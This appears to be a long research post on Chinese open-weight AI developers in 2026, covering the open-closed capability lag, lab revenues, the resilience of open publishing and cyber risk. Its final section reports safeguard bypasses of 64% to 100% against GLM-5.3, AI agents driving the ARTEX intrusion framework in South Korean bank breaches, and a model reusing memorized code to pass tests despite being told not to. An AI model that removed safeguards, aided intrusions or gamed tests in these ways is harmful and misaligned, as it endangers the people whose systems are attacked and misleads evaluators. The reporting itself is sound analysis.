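In July Lambert was less sure. Chinese labs seemed to be getting more from their money than American ones, and the gap Lambert had expected to widen was narrowing. Lambert added that if software engineering is the main market, a lag of only a couple of months there matters a lot. Brand, who used Kimi K3 for daily programming work, found its code simpler and easier to read than that of OpenAI's models. But when Brand had OpenAI's coding tool check the code, the tool found unusual cases that Kimi had missed. Brand used the cheaper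 GLM-5.2 for clean-up jobs because it was fast and good enough.

### Revenue since the summer

If models had already become a commodity, closed developers' income should have stalled as open models spread. Lambert's February view instead implies that income should have grown after each strong release and come mostly from the newest models.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic combined, annualised revenue | $30 billion at the start of 2026 | $105 billion in August |
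| Anthropic, quarterly revenue | $11.56 billion, second quarter | $16.96 billion, third quarter |
| Anthropic, operating result | Profit of $974 million, second quarter | Loss of $567 million, third quarter |
| OpenAI, annualised revenue | About $50 billion at the end of September | $50 billion at the end of November |

The first row comes from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), and Anthropic's quarterly figures come from *Anthropic IPO* (Financial Express). Annualised revenue projects recent sales over a full year, and companies have some freedom in how they calculate it. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected OpenAI's figure in October from about $70 billion to $50 billion.

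Through August, there was no sign that competition from Chinese models was hurting the two companies' sales. Their combined revenue grew three and a half times in eight months, while Chinese models took the top places on OpenRouter.

Anthropic's revenue growth then slowed from 145% in the second quarter to about 45% in the third. That rate would still more than quadruple revenue if it continued for a year, but it disappointed investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi mostly blames the products, saying that users disliked several versions of Opus, the strongest model had awkward data retention rules, and Astra, from Anthropic's American rival OpenAI, was impressive.

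Chinese models could have contributed to Anthropic's slower growth without anyone noticing, because customers who move routine work to DeepSeek spend less on Anthropic. There is some evidence of this shift from Vercel, a platform that passes developers' requests to many models, where open models handled 13% of the text in April and more than half in August. Yet Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of customers' spending there, leaving at most about a third for open models. Open models had taken on a large amount of cheap work, but most of the expensive work stayed with closed models.

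OpenAI's recent trouble is more serious. Its annualised revenue has not grown since the end of September and is nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. People familiar with the matter blame the weak debut of GPT-6.2. Sales had surged after GPT-6 in September. Lambert's argument predicts that revenue will rise with a good model and stall with a disappointing one, a pattern that would be hard to explain if buyers looked only at price.

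OpenAI's own price competition may also have hurt it. A customer who moves from Astra to GPT-6.2 Sol pays about 15% as much per task, and would have to run nearly seven times as many tasks to spend the same amount. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, argues that even a 90% price cut would not reduce total spending on AI while use keeps growing at its current pace. Even if he is right about the industry as a whole, spending on one company's models could still fall over two months.

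The labs' costs leave them little room for a slow year. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, almost 60% of its revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). It has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, equal to nearly 13 years of sales at the pace of the first half of 2026 but only about six at the pace of the third quarter. These bills are due whether or not sales keep growing, so even partial commoditisation could hurt the labs.

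Anthropic's figure that 80% of its revenue comes from models under six months old fits Lambert's argument best, because open models have taken roughly six months to catch up. Anthropic therefore seems to earn most of its money before a free equivalent exists. But some customers move to each new Claude simply because it is the latest, and the figure doesn't measure how much they would pay for a model that an open one had already matched.

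## Whether capabilities would spread more slowly without these companies

Without these companies, capabilities would probably spread a little more slowly, and only some of the time. For most of 2026 a specialist lab had the best open-weight model, and the lag behind the closed frontier in those months would have been the same if Xiaomi, Meituan and Ant had published nothing. The exception is four to six weeks in the autumn, when Xiaomi led alone. The three companies may matter more for what users pay, and for what would happen if the specialist labs stopped publishing.

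### Deleting the newcomers' models

A simple test is to delete a group's models from the list of open-weight releases, find the best score that remains, and work out the lag again. Let *S* be the best open score on a given day, *S*₋ₓ the best score without group *X*, and *T* the date on which a closed model first reached a score. The group has then taken

$$\Delta_X = T(S) - T(S_{-X})$$

days off the lag. Deleting models can't raise the best score, so Δ is never negative, and it is zero unless the group has first place to itself.

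The table shows the result after excluding the non-traditional developers, and then after also excluding the platform companies, such as Alibaba and Tencent. The scores come from different versions of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Date in 2026 | Best open-weight score | Without non-traditional developers | Without platform companies too | Time taken off the lag |
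|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | 54 (Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro) | 54 | 54 | None |
| 21 September | 46 (MiMo-V2.6-Pro) | 39 to 46 | 39 to 46 | Between nothing and about 15 weeks, for 26 to 44 days |
| Mid-November | 46 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 46 | 46 | None |

### April: a tie

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 took first place among open models on 20 April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026). Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro matched its score of 54 within days, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro followed at 52. The best score would still be 54 without Xiaomi, and also without the platform companies, since Alibaba's best open model had scored only 45 in March.

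Xiaomi's decision in March to hold back MiMo-V2-Pro had not moved the open frontier either, because Z.ai's GLM-5 was already ahead of it.

The April result somewhat understates Xiaomi's contribution, though. Removing Kimi K2.6 instead also leaves the best score at 54, so Moonshot also appears to have contributed nothing, even though the week's releases raised the open frontier by about four points from GLM-5's 50. Economists handle this kind of overlap with the Shapley value, which averages each member's contribution over every order in which the members could have arrived. All three models reached 52, so their developers share the first two points equally, and Xiaomi and Moonshot split the next two. Xiaomi and Moonshot therefore get about 1.7 points each, and DeepSeek gets about 0.7.

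Artificial Analysis reported that the best closed score had risen from 35 to 60 in a year. At that rate, Xiaomi's share equals about three and a half weeks of progress. That is a fair way to divide credit, but without Xiaomi, users in April would have downloaded Kimi instead of waiting three and a half weeks longer.

### September: Xiaomi alone in front

Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2.6-Pro* page ranks the model first among 114 large open-weight models, with 46 points on version 4.3.2 of the index. The next-best open model was between zero and seven points behind. Franzen gives DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 39 points, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 may well have been closer. *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index* (Cross, 2026) reported that Moonshot had published the model's weights on 27 July. K3's 57 points came from an older version of the index, and on the September version it must have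 had 46 or fewer, because MiMo ranked first.

At 25 points a year, a seven-point gap is about 15 weeks. That rate comes from an older version of the index, so the estimate is rough, but release dates also give an upper limit. In July, Kimi K3 ranked between two Anthropic models released on 28 May and 9 June. By 21 September, those closed models were 104 to 116 days old, so even if MiMo had eliminated the lag completely, it would have shortened it by only 15 to 17 weeks. If K3 was three points behind rather than seven, Xiaomi shortened the lag by about six weeks.

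Xiaomi's advantage did not last either. Without Xiaomi, anyone who wanted an open model at the 46-point level would have had to wait for someone else to publish one. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October, and Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that the weights would follow on 4 November, 44 days after Xiaomi's release. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page gives it 55 points, compared with 46 for MiMo on the same version of the index, so Kimi did replace MiMo as leader.

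DeepSeek may have caught up sooner. Its updated V4.1 Flash has the suffix 1017, presumably for 17 October, since earlier DeepSeek models had their dates in their names. This model scores three points higher than MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the newer version of the index. If it was also ahead at release, Xiaomi's lead lasted only 26 days.

Even the largest of these reductions in the lag are much smaller when averaged over the 338 days from 1 January to 5 December. A 15-week reduction that lasted 44 days averages just under two weeks, and a six-week reduction that lasted 26 days averages about three days.

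The test would have found a bigger effect for a company that was ahead of all other open developers. In July 2025, Qwen3 from Alibaba, a platform company, became the first open model in Epoch AI's table to match OpenAI's o1. Without it, open developers might not have matched o1 until 6 November, when Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking passed o1's score, a delay of up to 104 days.

### November and December: Moonshot alone in front

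By mid-November Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro had slipped to fifth on version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, tied with Ant's Ling 3.1 Flash at 30. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led with 46 (47 by the end of the month), followed by DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at 33, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 at 32, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 31. Removing Xiaomi, Ant and every platform company from the ranking would leave Moonshot's 13-point lead over DeepSeek unchanged.

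Kimi K3.1 Pro also leads large open models on a broader measure, Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which estimates general ability from all the company's tests, much as Epoch's index does. *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, also from Artificial Analysis, puts K3.1 Pro at 341 on the index and Tencent's Hy4 second at 327. K3.1 Pro also came first among open models, and 13th overall, in a ranking based on real use. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* describes this ranking, which covers more than 17,500 sessions in which people used AI agents for long tasks and counts signals such as complaints, corrections and failed commands.

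*Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 4 December 2026) gives a lag of 93 days. That figure is also for Moonshot's model, so it does not involve the consumer companies.

### Before and after they arrived

Meituan published its first large model in September 2025, and Xiaomi followed in December. If their arrival mattered a lot, the lag should have fallen afterwards, and on one index it did. yaroslavvb measured it at 9.8 months when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, 2.2 months for DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026, and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026.

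Other companies deserve most of the credit for the narrowing gap, which yaroslavvb attributes to DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. Of the 324 open models in that analysis, only 23 beat every earlier open model when they came out. A typical new open release therefore has about a 7% chance of advancing the open frontier, and a newcomer's first model probably has a lower chance.

Epoch AI's index shows the opposite, with an average lag about a month longer in early 2026 than before. The open models that set records on it from December to May were DeepSeek's V3.2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. Specialist labs made all four, so under the removal test, excluding consumer companies' models adds no delay in that period.

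The rise in the lag doesn't show that the newcomers slowed the spread of capabilities. Closed developers were releasing models faster over the same months, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the two effects. Trends in the lag have also been poor guides to its future. Dborin, in *Prediction*, forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but on that date the best open model was still at least 11 points short.

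### What deleting models leaves out

The removal test assumes that every other developer would have acted exactly as they did without Xiaomi and Meituan. That is surely wrong, but it is not obvious whether the error overstates or understates the two companies' effect on how fast capabilities spread.

Competition from the newcomers could make rivals release models sooner. DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* notes that open models regularly outdid one another over the preceding year. Each new leader gives the others a reason to move faster. A lab that markets itself to programmers as the best open option, for example, loses that selling point when a phone maker releases a better open model.

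Moonshot's release dates, however, give little sign that it hurried. It published the weights of Kimi K2.5 on 27 January, K2.6 on 20 April, K3 on 27 July and K3.1 Pro on 4 November, leaving gaps of 83, 98 and 100 days. If Xiaomi's win in September had sped Moonshot up, the last gap should be the shortest, but it is the longest. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one lab and K3.1 Pro might otherwise have taken 120 days. DeepSeek's October update came 26 days after MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which is consistent with a response, though DeepSeek often updates its models anyway.

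Capabilities also spread through published methods. Lambert considers building on one another's work a great advantage for Chinese labs. Xiaomi released its reinforcement-learning toolkit along with MiMo-V2.6, including a training framework, a smaller model and about 7,000 practice tasks with automatic graders, according to ClawBeat's *Xiaomi's affordable flagship AI leads the open models* (2026). Xiaomi's own training used 1,568 tasks per round, so the public set is enough for more than four rounds without repeating a task. Lambert argues that training on a stronger model's answers matters less now that models learn so much from practice. Graded practice tasks are expensive to write, and Xiaomi's release gives some for free to small labs that can't afford to write their own.

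Xiaomi has also published work on the software around a model. In June it released MiMo Code, an open-source coding agent that keeps a memory between sessions. A separate framework, HarnessX, rewrites a model's instructions, memory and tools as it runs. Xiaomi reported an average gain of 14.5 percentage points across 15 combinations of models and tests, without changing the models. If the gains hold up elsewhere, the method would also help people who don't use MiMo, including customers of closed models. That would spread capabilities widely, but it wouldn't shorten the lag if everyone's models improved equally.

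It is too early to see most of this in the results. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by further training K3 with reinforcement learning on tasks from hundreds of fields, which sounds like Xiaomi's approach. But Moonshot very likely planned the work before Xiaomi's release, since it announced the model only about a month later.

These companies also compete with specialist labs for people and chips, which may offset some of what they contribute. Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's model team, came from DeepSeek, so whatever she adds to MiMo is partly a loss to DeepSeek. Z.ai and Moonshot are already short of chips, and if Xiaomi had stayed out, some of the chips it uses might have gone to labs with a better record of advancing the frontier. Meituan competes less directly for Nvidia hardware because it used Chinese chips, but Huawei's output is limited too. Newcomers bring in money that specialist labs don't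 have, but this helps only to the extent that a shortage of money is what limits progress.

Xiaomi's lead in September may have come from another company's model. According to ClawBeat's summary of a story in The Decoder, Anthropic accused Xiaomi of "illegal distillation" from Claude. Anthropic did so about two weeks after American security agencies published a list of six distillers that did not include Xiaomi. If the accusation is right, some of the capabilities Xiaomi spread came from Claude, which other Chinese developers were also using, and one of them could have spread those capabilities instead.

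### Users and prices

The effect on reach depends on what Xiaomi's users would have done otherwise. In January 2026, MiMo-V2-Flash handled 27.2% of the tokens that went to OpenRouter's ten most-used open models. If a fraction *f* of that traffic had moved to other open models without Xiaomi, open models would have lost

$$27.2\% \times (1 - f)$$

of their use. If nobody switched, the loss would be more than a quarter. If nine in ten did, it would be 2.7%.

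The nine-in-ten figure is believable for a router, where developers can switch models mostly by changing a name in a program, and often do. Lambert and Brand found that Meta's Llama models fell from 37.4% of these tokens in January 2025 to nothing by August. DeepSeek fell from 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% in January 2026. People who left those models so quickly would presumably have found a substitute for MiMo as well.

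The ranking of companies looks different by downloads, and Xiaomi has very few. Companies that run an open model on their own servers are the users least likely to switch and often keep the model for good, and very few of them seem to have chosen Xiaomi. Lambert and Brand estimate that DeepSeek has 47% of downloads among models with more than 250 billion parameters, and Qwen has 44% among those with fewer than 10 billion.

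Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Ant's Ling 3.1 Flash also have few hosts. In November, Artificial Analysis' table had four listings from hosting providers for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, one of them from Xiaomi itself, and only Ant's own for Ling 3.1 Flash. It had 29 for GLM-5.3, 26 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 18 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A model with one host reaches people in much the same way as a closed one. Xiaomi's licence is looser than Moonshot's, so the licence can't be what puts hosts off.

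The argument that Xiaomi speeds the spread of capabilities is strongest on the price of a given level of ability. For a few weeks, Xiaomi offered the best open model at a very low price. In September, running the index's tests on its MiMo-V2.6-Pro cost $0.13 per task. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the better model that then took the lead, cost $2.11 per task on the same tests, 16 times as much. Kimi also takes much more compute to run, with 104 billion parameters active per token compared with MiMo's 42 billion.

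By mid-November, other developers offered open models that matched the price of Xiaomi's MiMo and scored slightly higher. MiMo, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small all cost $0.18 per task on the new version of the index. Without Xiaomi, a buyer looking for a cheap open model would have paid the same for a slightly better one. Xiaomi may have pushed DeepSeek to keep its prices down, but DeepSeek was already cutting them before Xiaomi's big cut in May.

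### If other developers stopped publishing

The argument for resilience is that more open developers make it more likely that somebody will keep publishing. If each of *n* developers stays open with a probability of one half, and each decides independently, the chance that at least one does is

$$P = 1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

This is 87.5% for three developers and 96.9% for five.

The open-model list in late November gives a realistic value for *n*. Nine Chinese developers had the highest-scoring large models on the Progress Index: Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, StepFun, MiniMax, Tencent, Alibaba, Ant and Xiaomi. Excluding Ant and Xiaomi leaves seven, and also excluding Tencent and Alibaba leaves the five specialist labs. By the formula, nine developers give 99.8%, seven give 99.2% and five give 96.9%. If the decisions were independent, the consumer companies would add almost no insurance,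 because there are already enough specialist labs.

But the developers aren't independent. They answer to the same government, and an order from Beijing against publishing strong models would bind Xiaomi as much as DeepSeek. They also depend on the same limited supply of chips, and some own stakes in others, as Alibaba does in Moonshot.

A small change to the sum shows how much this matters. Keep each developer's own odds at one half, but suppose that there is a 20% chance of an order that closes all of them at once. Each developer must then stay open 62.5% of the time when there is no order, and the chance that at least one does is

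$$P = 0.8 \times \left(1 - 0.375^n\right)$$

| Developers | Independent decisions | With a 20% chance that all close together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.5% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 79.4% |
| 7 | 99.2% | 79.9% |
| 9 | 99.8% | 80.0% |

The chance can't exceed 80%, however many developers there are. Adding two consumer companies to the five specialist labs raises it by half a percentage point. More Chinese companies wouldn't protect against a Chinese ban, but a good open model from Thinking Machines or Amazon would.

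The newcomers could also keep open models available if investors' demand for revenue led all the specialist labs to close theirs. Xiaomi sells phones and has much less to gain from closing. If the five labs stopped together, and Xiaomi and Ant each independently had a 50% chance of staying open, there would be a 75% chance that at least one did. Including Tencent and Alibaba at the same odds would raise this to about 94%, though both sell cloud services and may feel some of the same pressure as the labs.

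The one-half figure is only an illustration. Xiaomi published the weights of three of its four main models between December 2025 and September 2026, holding back MiMo-V2-Pro. Specialist labs also decide release by release. MiniMax launched M3 before publishing its weights, which it planned to do within about ten days, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M3* (2026). Competition also works against all developers closing together, because one that stays open picks up the users its rivals leave behind, and this reward grows as more of them close.

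The consumer companies had considerable value as a backup to the Chinese specialist labs in the spring and autumn, but most of it had gone by the end of the year because their models had fallen back to the level of other developers' models. If the specialist labs had all published nothing in April, Xiaomi's model would still have kept the open frontier at 54 points. In September, it was the frontier. In November, without the specialist labs' models, MiMo and Ling would have left users with 30 points instead of 46, and Inkling 2 Small, from an American start-up, would have given them 31.

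### How large the effect is

Anyone who believes the effect is large has to rely on influences the removal test can't measure. They could argue that when about 100 people at a phone company produced the best open model in the world, it must have encouraged other companies to try. They could add that the practice tasks and training tools the team published will help every smaller lab, and that its low prices made it harder for others to charge more. And if competition shortens each rival's release cycle by only a tenth, a lab that publishes every 100 days would release each new model ten days sooner after the last, an effect about as large as the direct effect of Xiaomi's lead, or larger.

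The opposing argument is that the field is too crowded for one company to matter. Three labs reached 52 points or more in a single week in April. Moonshot and probably DeepSeek passed Xiaomi within weeks in the autumn. Meituan's LongCat-2.0, despite its size, never came near first place on the index. Most open models get almost no users, and MiMo's users could easily switch to another model. Epoch's measure of the lag rose after these companies arrived. On this view, Xiaomi is one of several good labs, and people would notice its departure only because the company is well known.

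The second argument has more evidence on lag. The direct effect on the lag was zero on most days of 2026 and averaged less than two weeks over the year, more likely a few days. Indirect effects could plausibly double that or cancel it, and Moonshot's release dates and the record of published methods give little reason to expect more. This holds for all the non-traditional developers together, because Xiaomi was the only one that ever led.

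The effect on reach is modest and less certain. Xiaomi gave programmers who buy tokens through routers a very good, cheap model some weeks earlier than they would otherwise have had one, and it probably added to the pressure on prices. It did little for companies that run models on their own servers, and Meituan and Ant did less than Xiaomi for both groups. Data on where MiMo's users came from and what they used before would reduce the uncertainty more than another benchmark would.

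The resilience claim is the strongest of the three, but it depends on commercial pressure leading the specialist labs to close their models, which hasn't happened. If it did, having a few companies that don't rely on model sales could make a real difference. But Xiaomi or Ant would have to keep their models close to the frontier, which takes a new model every few months, and still be willing to pay for that after a year in which phone profits fell by two-thirds.

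## The spread of dangerous capabilities

Having many open developers makes it hard for anyone to cut off the supply of strong models, even when a model turns out to be dangerous. The best evidence of this danger comes from cybersecurity, where testers can measure what a model can do and criminals already use AI. The leading open-weight model in this field is GLM-5.3, from the specialist lab Z.ai, and the consumer companies hardly appear in the evidence so far.

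### Why nobody can undo a release

A company that finds a problem in its closed model can change the model or add a filter for every user at once, and it can suspend customers who are abusing it. With an open model, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and the old version works for as long as somebody keeps a copy.

Safeguards are also weaker when people run a model themselves. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests and run separate software that checks its inputs and outputs. That software stays on the developer's servers, so people who run their own copy don't have it. The trained refusals are part of the weights, which anyone with a copy can alter. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) notes that users of open-weight models can remove the models' safety controls. CAISI, the US government's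 AI testing centre, has warned that people who host Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 themselves can get around its safeguards.

A model's size partly limits who can run it. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which at one byte each are too many to fit on a single Nvidia R200 GPU. That rules out most casual users, but an organised group can rent a server or use a hosting provider. A host can block requests or close accounts, but its customers can then try another.

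ARTEX is a program that directs AI models through security tests of a network. Its developer published it in July 2026 and took it down on 8 October, after reports that criminals were using it. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes modified versions, archived copies and a paid edition that are still in circulation. In early November, researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet, though some presumably belonged to legitimate testers.

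### GLM-5.3 and the cyber lag

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners took part in the evaluation, and Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

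GLM-5.3 uses the same pretrained base as GLM-5.2, so all of its improvement came from the later stages of training. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* page reports that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" and that scores on tests of exploiting security flaws more than doubled. Xiaomi's figure of $2.62 million for MiMo-V2.6-Pro suggests that these later stages can be fairly cheap. A lab may therefore develop a dangerous capability unexpectedly and without a large new pretraining run.

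On 17 September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Its position relative to the closed frontier depends on who is measuring:

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Closed model or level it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | About 5 months |
| AISI and CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | About 4 months |
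| Barry | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Closed frontier on Epoch's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

The first two rows come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* covers them in more detail. AISI tested models on 70 separate tasks at four levels of difficulty, and on whether they could work through simulated networks on their own. It estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier overall, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The separate tasks gave a lag of four to five months, so the longer estimates presumably come from the simulated networks.

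Anthropic's comparison suggests a shorter lead for the closed developers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, has a strong ability to build complete attacks without human help. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a little over four months after Mythos Preview launched on 7 April. That seems to conflict with the six to seven months that Barry reports, but the dates may explain part of the difference, since Barry published on 16 October, just over six months after Mythos Preview launched.

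GLM-5.3 is still far from reliable at carrying out cyberattacks. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated attacks that required many steps, each depending on earlier ones, and it completed three of them at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had not seen a better result from an open-weight model.

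Some of its other scores probably overstate its skill. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, code memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the researchers examined. The model repeatedly reproduced memorized code even when explicitly told not to. Closed models also use memorized code, so this weakens the tests more than it changes the comparison between open and closed models.

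The evidence on safeguards is more one-sided. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's protections in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple methods that failed against protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but testers without that competing interest found similar results. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive-cyber tasks or its biology tasks that could serve either medicine or weapons, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

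CAISI found that GLM-5.2 helped with developing attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but seemed harder to trick or hijack than other Chinese open models.

### The South Korean bank breaches

In the autumn of 2026, criminals stole data from at least seven South Korean financial firms. The thefts themselves are well documented because the firms disclosed them. Shinhan Bank reported 25,727 affected customers and Yegaram Savings Bank about 40,000. The disclosures listed in Korea JoongAng Daily's *From banks to lenders, suspected AI hacks expose cracks* total about 68,000 people and business customers. The stolen records included names, incomes and loan limits. The country's financial regulator saw no sign that the thieves had obtained data they could use directly to make payments.

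The attackers probed less protected systems that employees, contractors and loan agents use, instead of going straight for the banks' core networks, according to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026). Investigators found traces of ARTEX on a server they believe the attackers used.

Over a few days, officials became more confident that AI had played a role. On 4 October the regulator's chairman said only that he could not rule it out. Two days later South Korea's president said that signs of AI agents had emerged in at least some of the attacks (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). By 8 October the police had linked 28 internet addresses to the attacks, most of which concealed the attacker's real traces. They had not established whether the attacker was one person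 or a group (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*).

Most of what is known about the models comes from the American security company CrowdStrike, which examined files the attacker had left exposed online. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* summarises its findings. ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, so a headline that mentions Claude tools doesn't necessarily mean a Claude model did the hacking.

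CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. Press reports of a 26-year-old suspect in Guangdong province are based on a CV that the attacker asked the AI to write, which is much weaker evidence. The first birth date entered for the CV would make the person 19. A man who answered a call to a phone number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*.

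In November the FBI listed the Korean thefts among the notable ARTEX campaigns. Early figures in such notices may be unreliable. The same notice originally described a separate attack, on customers of the backup service ConnectWise, as having enabled access to more than 2,250 organisations' systems, but the version reprinted six days later in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins.

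It is unclear how much the Korean attacks depended on open weights. ARTEX connects to outside models, so the attacker may have bought access to DeepSeek's model instead of running the weights. The seller could then have closed the account, though the attacker could have moved to another host. The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were the most common in the attackers' ARTEX installations it studied, because they are fairly capable, cheap and show no visible resistance to requests framed as security testing. In the Korean attacks, the attacker also had access to GLM-5.3, a stronger hacking model, but used it only as a supplement. For this kind of crime, how easily attackers can get and use a model seems to matter more than a month or two of lag in its capabilities.

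### How much time defenders have

Defenders can use a closed model before attackers get an open one that is equally good, so the lag gives them time to prepare. They are safe from a particular flaw only if

$$t_{\text{find}} + t_{\text{fix}} + t_{\text{install}} < \text{lag}$$

where the three times are those needed to find the flaw, write a correction and get it onto users' machines.

Anthropic gave Project Glasswing's members access to Mythos Preview on 7 April. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, to about 28 August, giving the defenders around 143 days in total. Fasano and colleagues report that Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

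Publishing a fix for a security flaw can help attackers, because it shows where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied this problem in the Firefox browser, which has about 200 million users, in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. The time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' computers is called the patch gap. Within that gap, GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A defender who finds thousands of flaws therefore has to publish thousands of fixes, each of which can help attackers until users install it.

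Browser makers can shorten the patch gap by shipping fixes sooner, but other factors that reduce defenders' time are harder to control. AISI's figures suggest that open models have been catching up faster on cyber skills, and GLM-5.3 shows that further training of an existing model can produce a large jump. Distillation may also help open models catch up. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but they have not proved it, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

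The South Korean case shows how institutions can waste the time they have. Regulators had been discussing since June whether to relax rules that separate banks' internal networks from outside services, so that banks could use AI to look for weaknesses, and were still considering it in October, after the attacks. KB Kookmin Bank took 67 hours and 41 minutes to detect its breach, and Shinhan took more than 15 hours. According to the FBI, some ARTEX attacks elsewhere went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. A longer lag would not have helped a bank that was slow to notice an intruder.

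### The case for publishing anyway

Lambert, an advocate of open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April. Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level, and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it, and now doubts that "fine" is the right word for an expensive and difficult period of repairs.

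Lambert's best point is that a working exploit is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, a criminal would still have to get people to visit a malicious website. The Korean thefts also required someone to choose the targets and look for buyers. But the FBI reports that ARTEX lets people with little technical skill run several intrusions at once, so some of those other steps are getting easier too.

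Defenders have practical reasons to want open weights. An outside tester can examine an open model without the developer's permission. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini write in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* that their security company, Hacktron, tests open models because a closed one may become unavailable under export controls, or its developer may quietly restrict security work, leaving customers unsure why it has stopped performing. Hacktron tested eight models on 15 real flaws that the makers of a web application had already fixed, and found that open models still trailed closed ones, but narrowly. The company isn't a neutral judge, because it would benefit from cheaper models.

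Criminals use closed models as well. The FBI lists Claude and GPT among the models that ARTEX can connect to. Amazon's decoy systems recorded AI agents looking for credentials to commercial models and using stolen keys to pay for further searches, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*. Amazon had moderate confidence that ARTEX was involved. Closed developers can at least cancel a stolen key once they notice the theft.

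A ban in one country would not remove the files from computers elsewhere. It would mainly affect law-abiding users, including the researchers and security staff who rely on the same models as the attackers. Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, makes this argument in *AI is knocking on banks' doors*. He wants developers to test dangerous uses thoroughly before release because widely distributed software is so difficult to recall.

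### What the consumer companies change

The measured cyber lag would be the same without the consumer companies' models. On 16 October, GLM-5.3 still ranked first among open-weight models on Epoch's cyber index, 25 days after Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro took first place on a general index. For ARTEX, the FBI lists DeepSeek, GLM, Grok, Kimi, Claude and GPT, none of which comes from Xiaomi, Meituan, Ant or Tencent.

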